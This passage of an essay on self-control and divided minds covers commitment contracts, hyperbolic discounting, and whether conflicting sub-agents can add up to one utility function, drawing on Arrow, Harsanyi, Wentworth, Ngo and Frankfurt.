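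These people paid to change their own behaviour, which is hard to explain if they were happy with it. But they did not do so in private. Marketers visited the savers at their homes or businesses, and a bank employee called on many of the smokers every week to collect deposits. According to J-PAL's summary of the smoking trial, *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, nobody knows how much of the effect came from the money at stake and how much from these visits. Savers may also have had reasons unrelated to temptation, such as keeping money out of a spouse's reach.

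### Who signs up

In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019), Carrera, Royer and colleagues found further reasons for caution in an experiment with 1,248 members of an American gym. Members chose between an unconditional $80 and $80 paid only if they went to the gym often enough over the next four weeks. Sixty-four per cent chose the conditional payment when it required at least 8 visits, 49 per cent when it required 12, and 32 per cent when it required 16.

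The experimenters also offered members $80 on the condition that they went to the gym fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 per cent accepted each of these contracts, though hardly anyone needs help to stay away from a gym. Carrera and colleagues report that about half of those who took a contract to exercise more also took one to exercise less. No single plan for self-control would explain both choices. Some members may have misjudged what the contracts were worth, and others may have felt they ought to say yes to the experimenters.

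Mistakes like these raise the number of people who sign an unpopular contract, even when those who want it and those who don't are equally likely to make them. Suppose that 5 per cent of people want a contract and that 10 per cent of each group choose wrongly. Then 4.5 per cent of people sign because they want it and 9.5 per cent sign by mistake, so most of the 14 per cent who sign don't want it. It is therefore risky to assume that the 11 per cent of smokers who signed all wanted to quit. Confusion doesn't so easily explain why the offer still had an effect six months after the money was no longer at stake, though a smoker who signed for a poor reason could have quit to save his deposit and then lost the habit.

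Carrera and colleagues used a better measure of whether people want to change. They asked gym members how often they expected to go if they earned various sums per visit, and how much they would pay for such an incentive. Someone who expects to go 8 times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she would pay more than that, she must want the incentive partly because it will get her to the gym. Mistakes in both directions should roughly cancel out in the average. On average, members valued each extra visit that an incentive would produce at between $1.78 and $3.00, beyond the money they would earn.

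Before asking any of these questions, the experimenters had told some randomly chosen members how often they had been to the gym and warned them that people tend to overestimate their future visits. These members put a higher value on the change in behaviour that an incentive would produce, over and above the money they expected to earn, but they were less likely to choose the $80 contracts to exercise more. Someone who knows that she may be ill, busy or lazy also knows that she may lose the $80. So Caplan can't infer from StickK's small market that few people want more self-control, because some may want it but see that a penalty is a bad way to get it.

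Many people who do sign commitment contracts lose money. In *When Commitment Fails*, John reports another Philippine trial, in which clients chose their own savings plan and the penalty for breaking it, and 55 per cent broke the plan and paid the penalty. John suggests that the penalties may have been too low to make them save. Overconfidence would explain why clients chose low penalties. A Cynic might say instead that they wanted only to look thrifty, but they paid real money for plans that failed.

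### A preference that reverses with time

A reader of Alexander's essay described procrastination without using either theory. He wanted his homework done but did not want to experience doing it. These wants don't contradict each other, just as someone can want a tooth out and dread the dentist. The drinker, too, may want to have stopped but dislike stopping, and what he does may depend on how near each seems when he chooses.

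The psychiatrist George Ainslie made this idea precise with a theory now called hyperbolic discounting. In a simple version, the present value of a reward is its amount divided by one plus the delay in days:

value = amount / (1 + delay)

Suppose that drinking at a party on day 10 is worth 50 to the man. If he stays sober, he will get a reward worth 100 on day 13, perhaps a day out with his children, whom his wife will not let him see after a binge. The table shows how much each reward is worth to him as the party approaches.

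| Seen from | Drinking on day 10 | Day out on day 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 50/11 = 4.5 | 100/14 = 7.1 |
| Day 5 | 50/6 = 8.3 | 100/9 = 11.1 |
| Day 8 | 50/3 = 16.7 | 100/6 = 16.7 |
| Day 10 | 50/1 = 50 | 100/4 = 25 |

Until day 8 he prefers the day out, and after day 8 he prefers to drink. Nothing about the party or the children has changed, and he has learned nothing new. His preference reverses because, in the formula, a reward's value rises very steeply just before it arrives. If he discounted rewards by a constant 10 per cent for each day of delay, the day out would be worth about 1.46 times as much as the drink whenever he considered them, so he would never change his mind.

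On this account, the man is telling the truth on day 0 when he says he wants to stay sober. He would pay to have someone take his name off the guest list, as the Naive Theory predicts. On day 10 he does what he most wants at that moment, as the Cynic's Theory predicts. Like the woman's scores for Thursday evening and Saturday morning, his two rankings don't fit a single utility function.

Hyperbolic discounting may also explain why a drinker might stop for a moderate payment but not to avoid losing his family. A prize for this week's clean test arrives within days, while a marriage may take years to fail. Caplan could answer that one more evening of drinking does little harm to a marriage but would lose the man the whole prize, so even a patient man might respond more to the prize.

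Experiments have often found that people discount roughly in this way, at least in the answers they give. Ashraf and colleagues asked the bank's clients to choose between hypothetical sums, once with the earlier payment due immediately and once with both payments months away. Women who were more impatient when the earlier payment was immediate than when both were delayed were more likely to open the restricted account. The link was similar among men but not statistically significant. The women's behaviour favours theories in which people have trouble with temptation and know it. Doubts about receiving later payments, or not thinking hard about an imaginary choice, could also produce such answers, but neither would give someone a reason to lock up her savings.

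People seem to be only partly aware of their own impatience. Carrera and colleagues fitted a related model to the gym data, in which a person multiplies every future benefit by the same fraction when she compares it with one she could have now. They estimated the fraction at 0.55, while members behaved as if they believed it was 0.84. People who underestimate their impatience will sign contracts they can't keep, which may be why so many of the smokers and savers failed.

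### Bargaining with later selves

Ainslie thinks of a person as a series of selves, each briefly in charge and each with its own ranking of options. The self on day 0 wants the self on day 10 to stay sober, but it will no longer be in charge by then. It can remove the choice in advance with a commitment device. Otherwise, Ainslie argues, it has to rely on something like a bargain between the selves, which he thinks is what people call willpower.

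Suppose the man can drink every evening, and each sober evening brings him something worth 100 three days later. Tonight's self would most like to drink and have all the later selves abstain, but the later selves will want the same exception. If the man thinks that drinking tonight means he will probably drink every night, he should compare a month of drinking with a month of sobriety.

By Ainslie's formula, thirty evenings of drinking, starting tonight, are worth 50/1 + 50/2 + … + 50/30 to the man now, or about 200. Thirty sober evenings are worth 100/4 + 100/5 + … + 100/33, or about 226. He therefore prefers to stay sober if he treats tonight as settling the whole month, even though he would rather drink, by 50 to 25, if he considered tonight alone.

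Ainslie calls a resolution of this kind a personal rule. The theory explains why a rule like "never" is often easier to keep than one like "only on special occasions". With the second rule, the self in charge can usually find something special about tonight and claim that drinking would set no precedent. The theory also explains how a single lapse could devastate someone like the man in Alexander's story, because he may now expect the rule to fail on other nights too.

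A weakness of the theory is that drinking tonight need not cause the man to drink tomorrow. If he notices this, he can drink tonight and resolve to start afresh in the morning. The bargain holds only as long as he treats each choice as evidence about the others, and a clever drinker can talk himself out of that. Willpower may well be this fragile, since people do talk themselves out of resolutions like that, but then the theory explains failures of willpower better than successes.

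Only one of these selves is in charge at a time, and they all share a memory and a body and use the same formula, so they are not sub-agents in the sense of parts that exist side by side. Ainslie's theory therefore gives little support to the idea that several processes with different aims are active in the man when he says he wants to stop.

### Planners, doers and self-command

Schelling studied self-command, his term for the way people use tactics to control their own future behaviour. Someone might give a friend their car keys before a party, keep no alcohol in the house, or order lunch before they are hungry. They might use much the same tactics to control somebody else, so Schelling treated such a person as if they were two people who are in charge at different times and want different things.

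His approach doesn't assume that the self who makes the plans is the better one. A man who hides his cigarettes on Sunday night and hunts for them on Monday is acting on what he wants both times, and he may be just as resourceful on Monday. To decide which self to side with, we would need some reason beyond the fact that one of them acted first.

In 1981, the economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin proposed a model in which two kinds of agent exist in the mind at the same time. A planner cares about the person's whole life, while a series of doers each care only about the present. The doers make the choices, but the planner can influence them by making an option less enjoyable, for instance through guilt about drinking, or by limiting their options, as a locked savings account does. Thaler and Shefrin compared the planner and doers to a firm's owner and managers.

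In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Alexander describes the "I" as the part of the mind that makes long-term plans and fights simpler instincts such as hunger. In this account, which side wins depends partly on which has brought better results in the past. Alexander doesn't know how true this is, and he notices that the "I" trying not to binge on crisps can also feel the desire to binge, so the desire seems to belong at least partly to the "I" as well.

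The planner comes closer than Ainslie's successive selves to being a sub-agent, because it has a lasting goal and works out how to reach it. But economists infer the planner from the same behaviour it is meant to explain. People save in locked accounts. A planner would do that, but so would a person without sub-agents who knows he is easily tempted.

### One person who finds temptation costly

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer developed this last possibility in 2001. In their theory, the drinker is one consistent agent who dislikes being tempted. He has preferences over what to drink and also over which options to have in front of him. Borah and Garg (2020), in *Torn between want and should*, summarise the formula. Each option x has a commitment utility u(x), which measures how good it would be if there were nothing else to choose, and a temptation value v(x). When someone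 picks x from a set of options, its worth to him is

u(x) − [highest v in the set − v(x)]

The part in brackets is the cost of self-control. It is zero if he takes the most tempting option, and it grows with the strength of the temptation he resists.

Suppose water has a commitment utility of 5 for the man and a temptation value of 0, and beer has a value of 2 on each measure. At a party with only water, he gets 5. At a party with both drinks, water is worth 5 − 2 = 3 to him and beer is worth 2 − 0 = 2. He drinks water at both parties, but he enjoys the second party less, and he would sacrifice up to 2 units of utility to have the beer taken away before he arrived. If the temptation value of beer rises to 4 on a bad day, water is worth only 5 − 4 = 1, less than beer's 2, so he drinks the beer.

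The theory explains why people would pay for commitment without supposing that their preferences reverse or that their minds contain two agents. It also predicts that people will sometimes pay to avoid a temptation they would have resisted anyway. A man whose only problem is a reversal of preferences has no reason to do this, because if he expects to drink water, having beer available does him no harm.

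One experiment tested this by giving people a tedious task and the chance to read a story while they did it. Between a quarter and a third preferred not to have the story available, although they expected to resist it. The experimenter then gave a random subset of them access anyway, and virtually all of them resisted it as predicted. For these people, choosing to bind themselves saved the effort of resisting, rather than stopping a later self from giving in.

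Gul and Pesendorfer's theory also implies that the man's choices at the table meet the conditions for a utility function, as long as u and v stay the same. The highest temptation value in the set is the same whichever option he picks, so he always chooses the option with the highest u + v. For water and beer, the totals are 5 and 4 on an ordinary day, so he chooses water, and 5 and 6 on a bad day, so he chooses beer.

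Some choices break this pattern. Borah and Garg give the example of a dieter who orders no cola when the only size is small, but orders the small one when the menu also offers a large. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so no fixed totals can explain it. Researchers have often observed people switching to the middle option like this. Borah and Garg explain it with two rankings, one for what a person thinks she should do and one for what she wants. She first rules out whatever is worst on the "should" ranking, then picks what she wants most from the rest. The small cola is ruled out when the only alternative is no cola, but adding a large one means the large is ruled out instead, and she can have the small one without guilt. Others have kept Gul and Pesendorfer's single agent and assumed instead that the effort of self-control rises faster than the temptation does.

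We therefore can't count the agents in a mind from its choices alone. In Drew Fudenberg and David Levine's model, a long-run self gives up some utility to influence a series of short-run selves. Borah and Garg note that this model can be rewritten as one of Gul and Pesendorfer's kind. An observer who saw only the drinker's choices could describe him either as a planner struggling with his doers or as a single agent who finds beer hard to refuse.

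If the single-agent version is right, then when the man says he wants to stop, he may be accurately reporting u, which ranks water above beer on good days and bad. But his choices follow u + v, which ranks beer first on a bad day. An economist who inferred his preferences only from what he drank would miss the ranking given by u, but she might find it by asking what he would pay for a party without beer.

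## Whether conflicting parts can add up to one utility function

A person with several competing aims may still have a utility function, as Gul and Pesendorfer's drinker illustrates. Whether she does depends on aggregation, which is how her sets of preferences combine into one.

Suppose that three parts of the woman's mind rank her possible Saturdays:

| Part | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
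|---|---|---|---|
| Image-minded | volunteering | overtime | rest |
| Comfort-seeking | rest | volunteering | overtime |
| Prudent | overtime | rest | volunteering |

If any one of these parts were in sole charge, she would have a utility function. Any difficulty comes from combining them.

### Taking a vote

Suppose she does whatever most of the parts prefer. She chooses volunteering over overtime, because the image-minded and comfort-seeking parts both prefer it. She chooses overtime over rest, because the image-minded and prudent parts do. But she chooses rest over volunteering, because the comfort-seeking and prudent parts do. Her preferences run in a circle, although no part's preferences do. (May's students got into a circle in the same way when they chose a spouse.)

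If the parts compare two options first and then compare the winner with the third, the option they consider last always wins. For instance, if they start with volunteering and overtime, volunteering beats overtime and then loses to rest. So what the woman does on Saturday could depend on the order in which the options occurred to her.

Each part could rank the three options in six ways, so three parts can combine in 216 ways, and only 12 of these lead to a circle like this. In all 12, every option is one part's first choice, another's second and another's last. If none of the woman's parts ranked volunteering last, a majority vote would give her an ordinary ranking. Circles become more likely as the number of options grows.

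McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that majority voting among individuals with orderly rankings can produce any pattern of preferences. We can construct the voters in pairs. The candid woman preferred volunteering to rest, rest to overtime, and overtime to volunteering. For the first preference, we give her one part that ranks volunteering, rest, overtime and another that ranks overtime, volunteering, rest. Both put volunteering above rest, and they cancel out on the other two comparisons. Two more parts give her the second preference and another two the third, so six orderly parts are enough to explain her circle. Six parts with different rankings could explain the opposite circle, or no circle at all, just as well.

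In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any alternative to majority voting that always produces a ranking has a serious drawback. He was writing about societies, but the proof also works if the voters are parts of a mind. It applies when there are at least three options and the rule uses only the voters' rankings. Arrow required the rule to turn every possible combination of rankings into one complete and transitive ranking. He also required that the person prefer A to B if every part does, and that her ranking of A and B depend only on how the parts rank those two, whatever they think of C. The only rules that meet these requirements are dictatorships, in which one particular part always gets its way.

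In a mind with a dictator, "what I want" names the utility function of one part. A mind without a dictator has to break one of the other conditions, and it plausibly could. The parts of one mind share a body and a history, so many combinations of rankings may never occur, and majority voting might work well enough for the rest. How the woman ranks volunteering against overtime could also depend on how her parts feel about rest. And Arrow's rules ignore how much each part cares.

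### Adding up strengths

Let us give each part's preferences a strength from 0 to 10, keeping the rankings the same:

| | Volunteering | Overtime | Rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-minded part | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Comfort-seeking part | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Prudent part | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| **Total** | **16** | **15** | **14** |
| **Total if the prudent part counts double** | **16** | **25** | **18** |

If the woman follows the totals, she prefers volunteering to overtime and overtime to rest, so her preferences are no longer circular. The same conflicting parts therefore produce circular preferences under one rule and a utility function under another. Premise 1, that several processes with different aims shape what a person does, is true in both cases. We can't conclude from it that she has no utility function unless we also know how the processes combine.

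But if the prudent part counts double, overtime comes first and volunteering comes last. The prudent part's own preferences don't determine whether it should count double, because the unit of utility is arbitrary, and 0, 20 and 8 represent those preferences exactly as well as 0, 10 and 4. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that measuring the strength of each voter's preferences on a separate scale does not avoid Arrow's result. Avoiding it also requires an exchange rate between the scales.

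Economists have long doubted that anyone can find such an exchange rate between two people. The prospects of finding one are better within one person, since her brain may score every option on a common scale. The simulated creature with four learners had a fixed exchange rate built in. If the woman's brain has a stable exchange rate, she has a utility function over her Saturdays, however much her parts disagree.

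But the rate may not be stable. If a heating bill arrives on Wednesday, the prudent part might count double from then on, and volunteering would go from the top of her ranking to the bottom. *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict* describes a man, Bob, who sees himself as both a vegan and a good family member. His veganism usually decides what he buys in the shops, and his wish for family harmony matters more when he visits his parents. The two conflict when his family cooks chicken for Christmas dinner. He feels guilty whichever one loses, and the guilt may lead him to make up for it, perhaps by donating to an animal charity after eating the chicken. In that case, the weight of each concern depends on the setting and on which of them lost last time. Bob could still have a utility function, but it would have to rank outcomes that include all this history, not just dinners.

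### Why a sum?

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that a weighted sum is the only possibility in an important class of cases. Suppose that each part meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions for choosing between gambles, and that the person as a whole meets them too. Suppose also that whenever every part is indifferent between two gambles, so is the person. Then her utility function must have the form

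U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + w₃u₃(x)

where the u's are the parts' utility functions and the w's are fixed weights. (There may also be a constant, which makes no difference to her choices.) If she also prefers whatever all the parts prefer, we can choose weights that are not negative.

To see why other rules fail, suppose the woman tries to be fair and judges each option by its value to the part that likes it least. All three Saturdays score 0, because each is some part's worst option. Now suppose she rolls a die that gives each option a one-in-three chance. The image-minded part can expect 5, the comfort-seeking part about 5.3 and the prudent part about 4.7, so rolling the die scores about 4.7. She would therefore rather roll the die than have any of the three Saturdays. No expected utility function allows this, because a gamble can't have a higher expected utility than every outcome it might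 produce.

Some theorists see examples like this as a reason to give up the independence condition, since drawing lots seems a sensible way to be fair. Others keep the condition and accept the sum, which can leave some parts with very little. If the image-minded part wanted as many Saturdays as possible at the food bank, and the comfort-seeking part wanted as many as possible at home, the part with the greater weight could get all 52. The outcome is less extreme if each extra Saturday is worth less to a part than the one before, because the sum is then highest when both parts get some.

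Harsanyi's theorem does not say what the weights are. The totals 16, 15 and 14 satisfy it, and so do 16, 25 and 18.

### Parts that believe different things

The formula also assumes that the parts agree about how likely each outcome is. Suppose the woman gets the chance to run a large charity, which might make her famous. One part of her wants fame and thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the job will bring it. Another part dreads fame and thinks the chance is only 0.1. For the first part, taking the job and becoming famous is worth 1, and taking it and staying unknown is worth −1. For the second part, these values are reversed. Turning the job down is worth 0 to both. The value of taking the job is then

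- for the part that wants fame, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8
- for the part that dreads fame, 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.8

Both parts strongly favour taking the job. But if we average their beliefs, the chance of fame is 0.5, and if we average their utilities, fame and obscurity are both worth 0. The job is then worth 0, the same as turning it down, so a woman with these averaged beliefs and utilities would be indifferent to a job that both parts want. If she took her utilities from the part that wants fame and her beliefs from the part that dreads it, the job would be worth −0.8, and she would refuse it.

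The economist Philippe Mongin proved in the 1990s that if the parts differ enough in both their beliefs and their utilities, a coherent whole that always respects their unanimous preferences must have the same preferences as one of them. A more sophisticated way of averaging the parts therefore won't solve the problem.

The parts agree only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the woman's chance of becoming famous. If they shared what they knew and settled on a probability of 0.9, the part that dreads fame would oppose the job. So she might do well to ignore their agreement and think harder about the odds.

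For a real person, the problem is only as serious as the parts' disagreement about facts, and most of the parts that theorists have proposed share most of their information. If two parts share their beliefs and meet Harsanyi's other conditions, their utility functions can always combine into a weighted sum. But a sub-agent acts on its own information, so the more fully a person's parts qualify as sub-agents, the harder it is to combine them into one utility function.

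### Giving every part a veto

Under a more cautious rule, the woman prefers A to B only if at least one part prefers A and no part prefers B. This rule needs no exchange rates. It leaves her with no preference among her three Saturdays, because the parts disagree about every pair.

Suppose her employer then offers to pay her for a day at the food bank. The prudent part prefers this to volunteering unpaid, and the other two parts don't mind. She therefore prefers paid volunteering to unpaid volunteering, but she still has no preference between paid volunteering and rest, because the comfort-seeking part would rather stay at home. This lack of preference differs from indifference, because if she had been exactly indifferent between unpaid volunteering and rest, she would prefer paid volunteering to rest.

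Her preferences are transitive but incomplete. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, worked out what happens to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in such cases. They dropped completeness and slightly strengthened continuity. The result is that a person's preferences meet the remaining conditions exactly when there is a set U of utility functions such that

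gamble p is at least as good as gamble q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U

where E_p(u) is the expected utility of p according to the function u. In other words, the person behaves like a committee whose members must all agree. If one function is enough, we are back with the original theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had mentioned in 1944 that a theory without completeness was possible and would need a "many-dimensional" kind of utility, but they thought it less satisfactory and did not develop it.

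Dubra and colleagues mention decision makers who consist of several agents, but the utility functions in the set need not correspond to anything in the mind. A person without parts who hasn't made up her mind can have preferences of the same form. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) extended the approach to uncertain beliefs by using a set of probabilities as well as utilities, so it could also describe parts that disagree about the facts.

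If the woman has preferences like these, "what I want" names a set of utility functions. Some statements about her wants are still true, such as that she wants the food bank to be a paid day rather than an unpaid one. But there is no answer to whether she wants to volunteer more than she wants to rest.

Incomplete preferences also give odd results with gambles. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two boxes contains a day's rest and which contains a day at the food bank, and somebody adds £5 to the left-hand box. If every part likes money at least a little, they all favour the left-hand box, because it offers the same chances plus £5. Yet once she learned what was in each box, she would prefer neither. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) examines whether the principle that favours the left-hand box holds for people with incomplete preferences.

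### A committee in the head

The online essay *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) uses the veto rule to model human minds. Its example is a man who prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain but won't swap either topping for the other. He isn't indifferent between the two, because he would refuse to swap even for a slightly better deal, so no utility function over toppings describes him. But nobody can take his money through a series of trades he would accept. He acts like a committee with one member who wants pepperoni, another who wants mushrooms, and a rule that both must approve any change.

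The essay argues that such a committee can represent any non-circular preferences over a finite number of options. It suggests that people behave roughly like such committees, because their choices often depend on how they reached their present position. The woman goes to the food bank if she is already on Saturday's rota and stays at home if she isn't, because in each case some part of her vetoes the change. The students who asked so much for their mugs might also have had a part that objected to the sale, although this is only one of several possible explanations.

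*Why Subagents?* also defines the smallest committee that would explain a given pattern of preferences. The woman has no preference between any two of the three Saturdays, and a committee of two is enough to explain this. One member ranks volunteering first, overtime second and rest third, and the other ranks them in reverse. We invented three parts for her, but her preferences give no evidence of a third.

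A reader asked whether the man would choose pepperoni or mushroom if he had no pizza to start with. Wentworth replied that the preferences don't settle this, and that the answer depends on the committee's internal structure. This is a large gap in the woman's case, because a free Saturday often has no obvious starting point.

Another reader thought that the argument depended mostly on the veto rule and showed what happens without it. In an example credited to the researcher Andrew Critch, one part of a person wants work and another wants friendship, and only the friendship part can sabotage the other. If she works and never sees her friends, that part makes her burn out. She then moves from burnout to friendship, and from friendship to having both. These moves fit a single ranking with work at the bottom, then burnout, then friendship, then both. An observer would conclude that she has a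 utility function and prefers burnout to work. But neither part wants burnout, so even perfectly coherent behaviour may include a preference that no part of the person holds.

The more parts have a veto, the harder it is to find an option they all accept. Some welfare economists call a division of goods fair only if every self of every person considers it fair. In *Fairness for multi-self agents*, Bade and Segal-Halevi (2023) found that in some economies with more than two people, every efficient division leaves at least one self envious.

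### Deals between parts

Someone with incomplete preferences can avoid every money pump and still miss easy gains. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, a trader refuses to trade a mushroom for a pepper, or a pepper for two mushrooms. He has lost nothing, but if he had made both trades he would have an extra mushroom.

Four years after his first essay, Wentworth decided that a committee would not stay a committee. In *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), two friends share a pizza, and from time to time somebody offers to swap it for a different one. Either friend can refuse. They value the pizzas as follows:

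| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John refuses to swap mushroom for anchovy, and David refuses to swap anchovy for pepperoni. Before any offers arrive, each could promise to stop refusing. If one swap would come up more often than the other, they can let a random draw decide whether each promise takes effect, with the odds set so that they have anchovy exactly as often as before. They will then have pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, so both are better off.

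The promises fill gaps in the pair's joint preferences. Wentworth and Lorell argue that any committee has a reason to make such deals when one option is better than another and the committee can't compare a third option with either. When no gaps are left, the committee ranks the options as a single agent with a utility function would.

The woman's committee has a gap of this kind, because it prefers paid to unpaid volunteering but can't compare either with rest. Suppose the part that cares about her image sometimes lets her swap an unpaid day for rest, and the part that wants comfort sometimes lets her swap rest for a paid day. She could then rest as often as before and be paid for more of her days at the food bank.

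The argument has several weak points, some of which Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. The friends have to expect the same offers, or they may not find odds that suit them both. They ignore the future when considering a swap, yet plan ahead when making the deal. They also have to keep their promises. A contract between two people can rely on courts or friendship, but it is unclear what would hold part of a mind to its word. Ainslie's personal rules are the nearest thing to such a contract, and people often break them.

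Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, replied that a person with gaps in her preferences needn't lose out. Suppose the woman gives up a paid day at the food bank for a day's rest, since she has no preference between them. Then she gives up the rest for an unpaid day, again having no preference, and ends up with something worse than she started with. On Petersen's rule, she looks ahead at the plans open to her and rules out any plan that is worse than another. If several are left, she also rules out those that were worse than a plan she could have chosen earlier. She may take the rest, but she will then refuse the unpaid day. Petersen proves that someone who follows this rule avoids such losses without filling in all the gaps.

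A reader of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the rule still fills in the gaps in the person's preferences, only at the start, when the person picks a plan. Petersen answers with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. If it picks the hay at random and starts walking, we can predict that it will end up there. But it would have been just as willing to set off for the water, so the walk doesn't show that it preferred hay.

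The two sides largely agree about what the mule will do, but its case shows a risk in inferring wants from behaviour. If the woman chooses more or less at random to rest and then sticks to her plan, a friend could predict what she does every Saturday from a utility function that ranks rest first, even though she would have had no such ranking before she made the plan.

### Agreeing how to decide

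Adding up strengths works only if the numbers are accurate. If the prudent part claimed that overtime was worth 12 to it instead of 10, overtime would win 17 to 16. The other parts would then have a reason to exaggerate too.

In 2025, the researcher Richard Ngo proposed a theory of "coalitional agency" that addresses this problem. He suggests that the parts look for a procedure that gives none of them a reason to cheat, as when one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a slice. They could draw lots, vote, or let each part control one kind of decision. The comfort-seeking part might control Saturdays and the prudent part spending. Ngo thinks the parts would bargain over procedures because they can't foresee every choice the person will face. In his more elaborate version, they also bet against each other about what will happen and bid for the right to carry out a plan.

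Drawing lots also avoids Arrow's theorem, which applies only to rules that always give the same ranking for the same preferences. If the woman picked a part at random and followed its first choice, she would volunteer, work or rest with equal probability. Her friend could learn these odds, but he couldn't infer from them which option she liked best.

A procedure need not have a goal of its own. If Ngo is right about people, "I want to volunteer" may describe the procedure's output this week, and that output may be different next week even if no part's preferences change.

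One objection is that any procedure not equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of the parts' utilities misses some possible improvement, so sensible parts would choose the sum. Ngo answers that parts which don't trust each other may accept some waste. For example, a married couple who divide their responsibilities will sometimes work at cross purposes. They could avoid this by letting one of them make every decision with the other's interests in mind, but few people would accept that arrangement.

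Ngo offered the theory as a rough sketch, and it rests on analogies with couples, companies and countries rather than on experiments. It also requires parts that can recognise when lying would benefit them. Parts as simple as a heater and an air conditioner cannot do this, and a mind made of such simple parts might combine their signals without any bargaining.

### How many parts could explain anything

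Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) showed in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* why it is difficult to settle these questions by watching what people choose. They imagined that we know what someone would pick from every possible menu of options, but not why. We may explain the choices with several rankings, as long as each choice is the best available according to at least one of them.

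With three ways to spend a Saturday, the woman faces three menus of two options and one menu of three. She could respond in 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways. A single ranking can explain only 6 of these, so her choices could disprove the claim that she has one. Two rankings can explain all 24. Suppose the candid woman, whose preferences between pairs run in a circle, picks volunteering from the full menu. A ranking with volunteering first, rest second and overtime last explains everything except her choice of overtime over volunteering, which the reverse ranking explains.

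The same holds for longer menus. With N options, N − 1 rankings can explain any behaviour, and as N grows, nearly all possible patterns of behaviour need that many. So if someone claims only that the woman has at least two conflicting parts, without saying what they want or when each takes over, her choices among three Saturdays cannot contradict the claim.

Kalai and colleagues suggest that an explanation of someone's choices is more convincing the fewer rankings it uses. One of their examples suits a divided mind quite well. A person tries to be as moral as possible, but if the most moral option would demand too much of her, she does what is best for herself. When she can only volunteer or rest, she volunteers. When she can also take in a homeless family for the weekend, she recognises this as the most moral option, finds it too demanding, and rests. Adding an option that she doesn't take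 has changed her choice from volunteering to rest. A single ranking can't explain this, but two rankings can, and we can say when she uses each.

If the story changes slightly, one ranking is enough. Suppose she does the most moral thing available if it is good enough, and otherwise does whatever is most comfortable. A single ranking that puts the good-enough options first, in order of goodness, and the rest below them, in order of comfort, describes her choices, even though two motives seem to be taking turns.

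Counting rankings can also exaggerate the number of motives. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake probably likes cake and doesn't want to look greedy. With eight slices, it takes three rankings by size to explain her choices, and none of them represents her wish not to look greedy. A voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left-to-right scale might be balancing two opposing motives. With 100 candidates, the method needs more than 40 rankings, because it explains each choice by a single ranking and can't represent a compromise.

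Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, studied theories that do allow compromise, in which several selves combine their preferences into each decision. They found that even a theory that specifies exactly how the preferences combine is typically untestable unless it also limits the number of selves, because adding selves lets it explain any choices. They count how often a person breaks the independence of irrelevant alternatives, as the woman does when the homeless family changes her choice, and relate this to the number of selves sufficient to explain her choices. An earlier version, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2008), shows that under one further assumption a theory generally needs at most five selves ("reasons") for each violation ("mistake").

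Sub-agents may still be real, but these results mean that evidence about how many there are and what each one wants has to come from something other than the choices they are meant to explain.

A related claim, that everyone has complete preferences, is easier to test. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, describe how data on a whole population's choices can count against it, and apply their methods to the 2018 elections in Ohio. Roughly, if something unrelated to how good the options are changes what people pick, some of those people probably had no firm ranking. Such a result would show gaps in people's preferences, but not whether parts with vetoes had caused them.

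A theorist could also fix the three parts and their strengths in advance. If the woman's friend moves away and nobody else knows how she spends her Saturdays, the image-minded part should have nothing left to gain. Without it, the totals are 6 for volunteering, 10 for overtime and 14 for rest, so the theorist would predict that she stops volunteering and stays at home. The theory would be wrong if she carried on at the food bank. But staying at home wouldn't show that she had three parts, because an undivided woman who cared about her image, comfort and money would do the same.

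## Whose want "what I want" names

Suppose the woman's mind contains an image-minded part, a comfort-seeking part and a prudent part, and that they never settle on one ranking. She still says "I want to volunteer on Saturdays", with a single "I". Philosophers disagree about what that "I" refers to when a person is divided. Some think one of her desires or judgements represents what she wants, while others think the "I" doesn't refer to anyone until she has unified herself.

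### The desire she wants to act on

In a 1971 article, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. A drinker may want whisky and also want to be rid of that want. Frankfurt was most interested in cases where someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act, which is more than wanting to have the desire. In one of his examples, a doctor who treats drug addicts wants to feel their craving to understand them better, but he doesn't want it to make him take the drug.

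Frankfurt then compares two addicts who each crave a drug and also want to stay off it. One hates his addiction and wants his desire to stay clean to win. When the craving wins, he can say that a force other than his own made him take the drug. The other doesn't care which desire wins, so he has no side in the conflict.

On this account, "what I want" names the desire that the speaker wants to act on. The drinker who tells his wife he wants to stop is telling the truth if he wants to act on that desire, even on an evening when he drinks. This gives defenders of the Naive Theory a reason to call one of the drinker's preferences the real one.

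The woman could use the same account without knowing how much of her sentence comes from a wish for approval. If she wants sympathy to decide what she does on Saturdays, and wishes her friend's opinion made no difference, she has sided with sympathy. But her wish to be moved by sympathy may also come partly from a wish for approval, because sympathy looks better than vanity as a motive.

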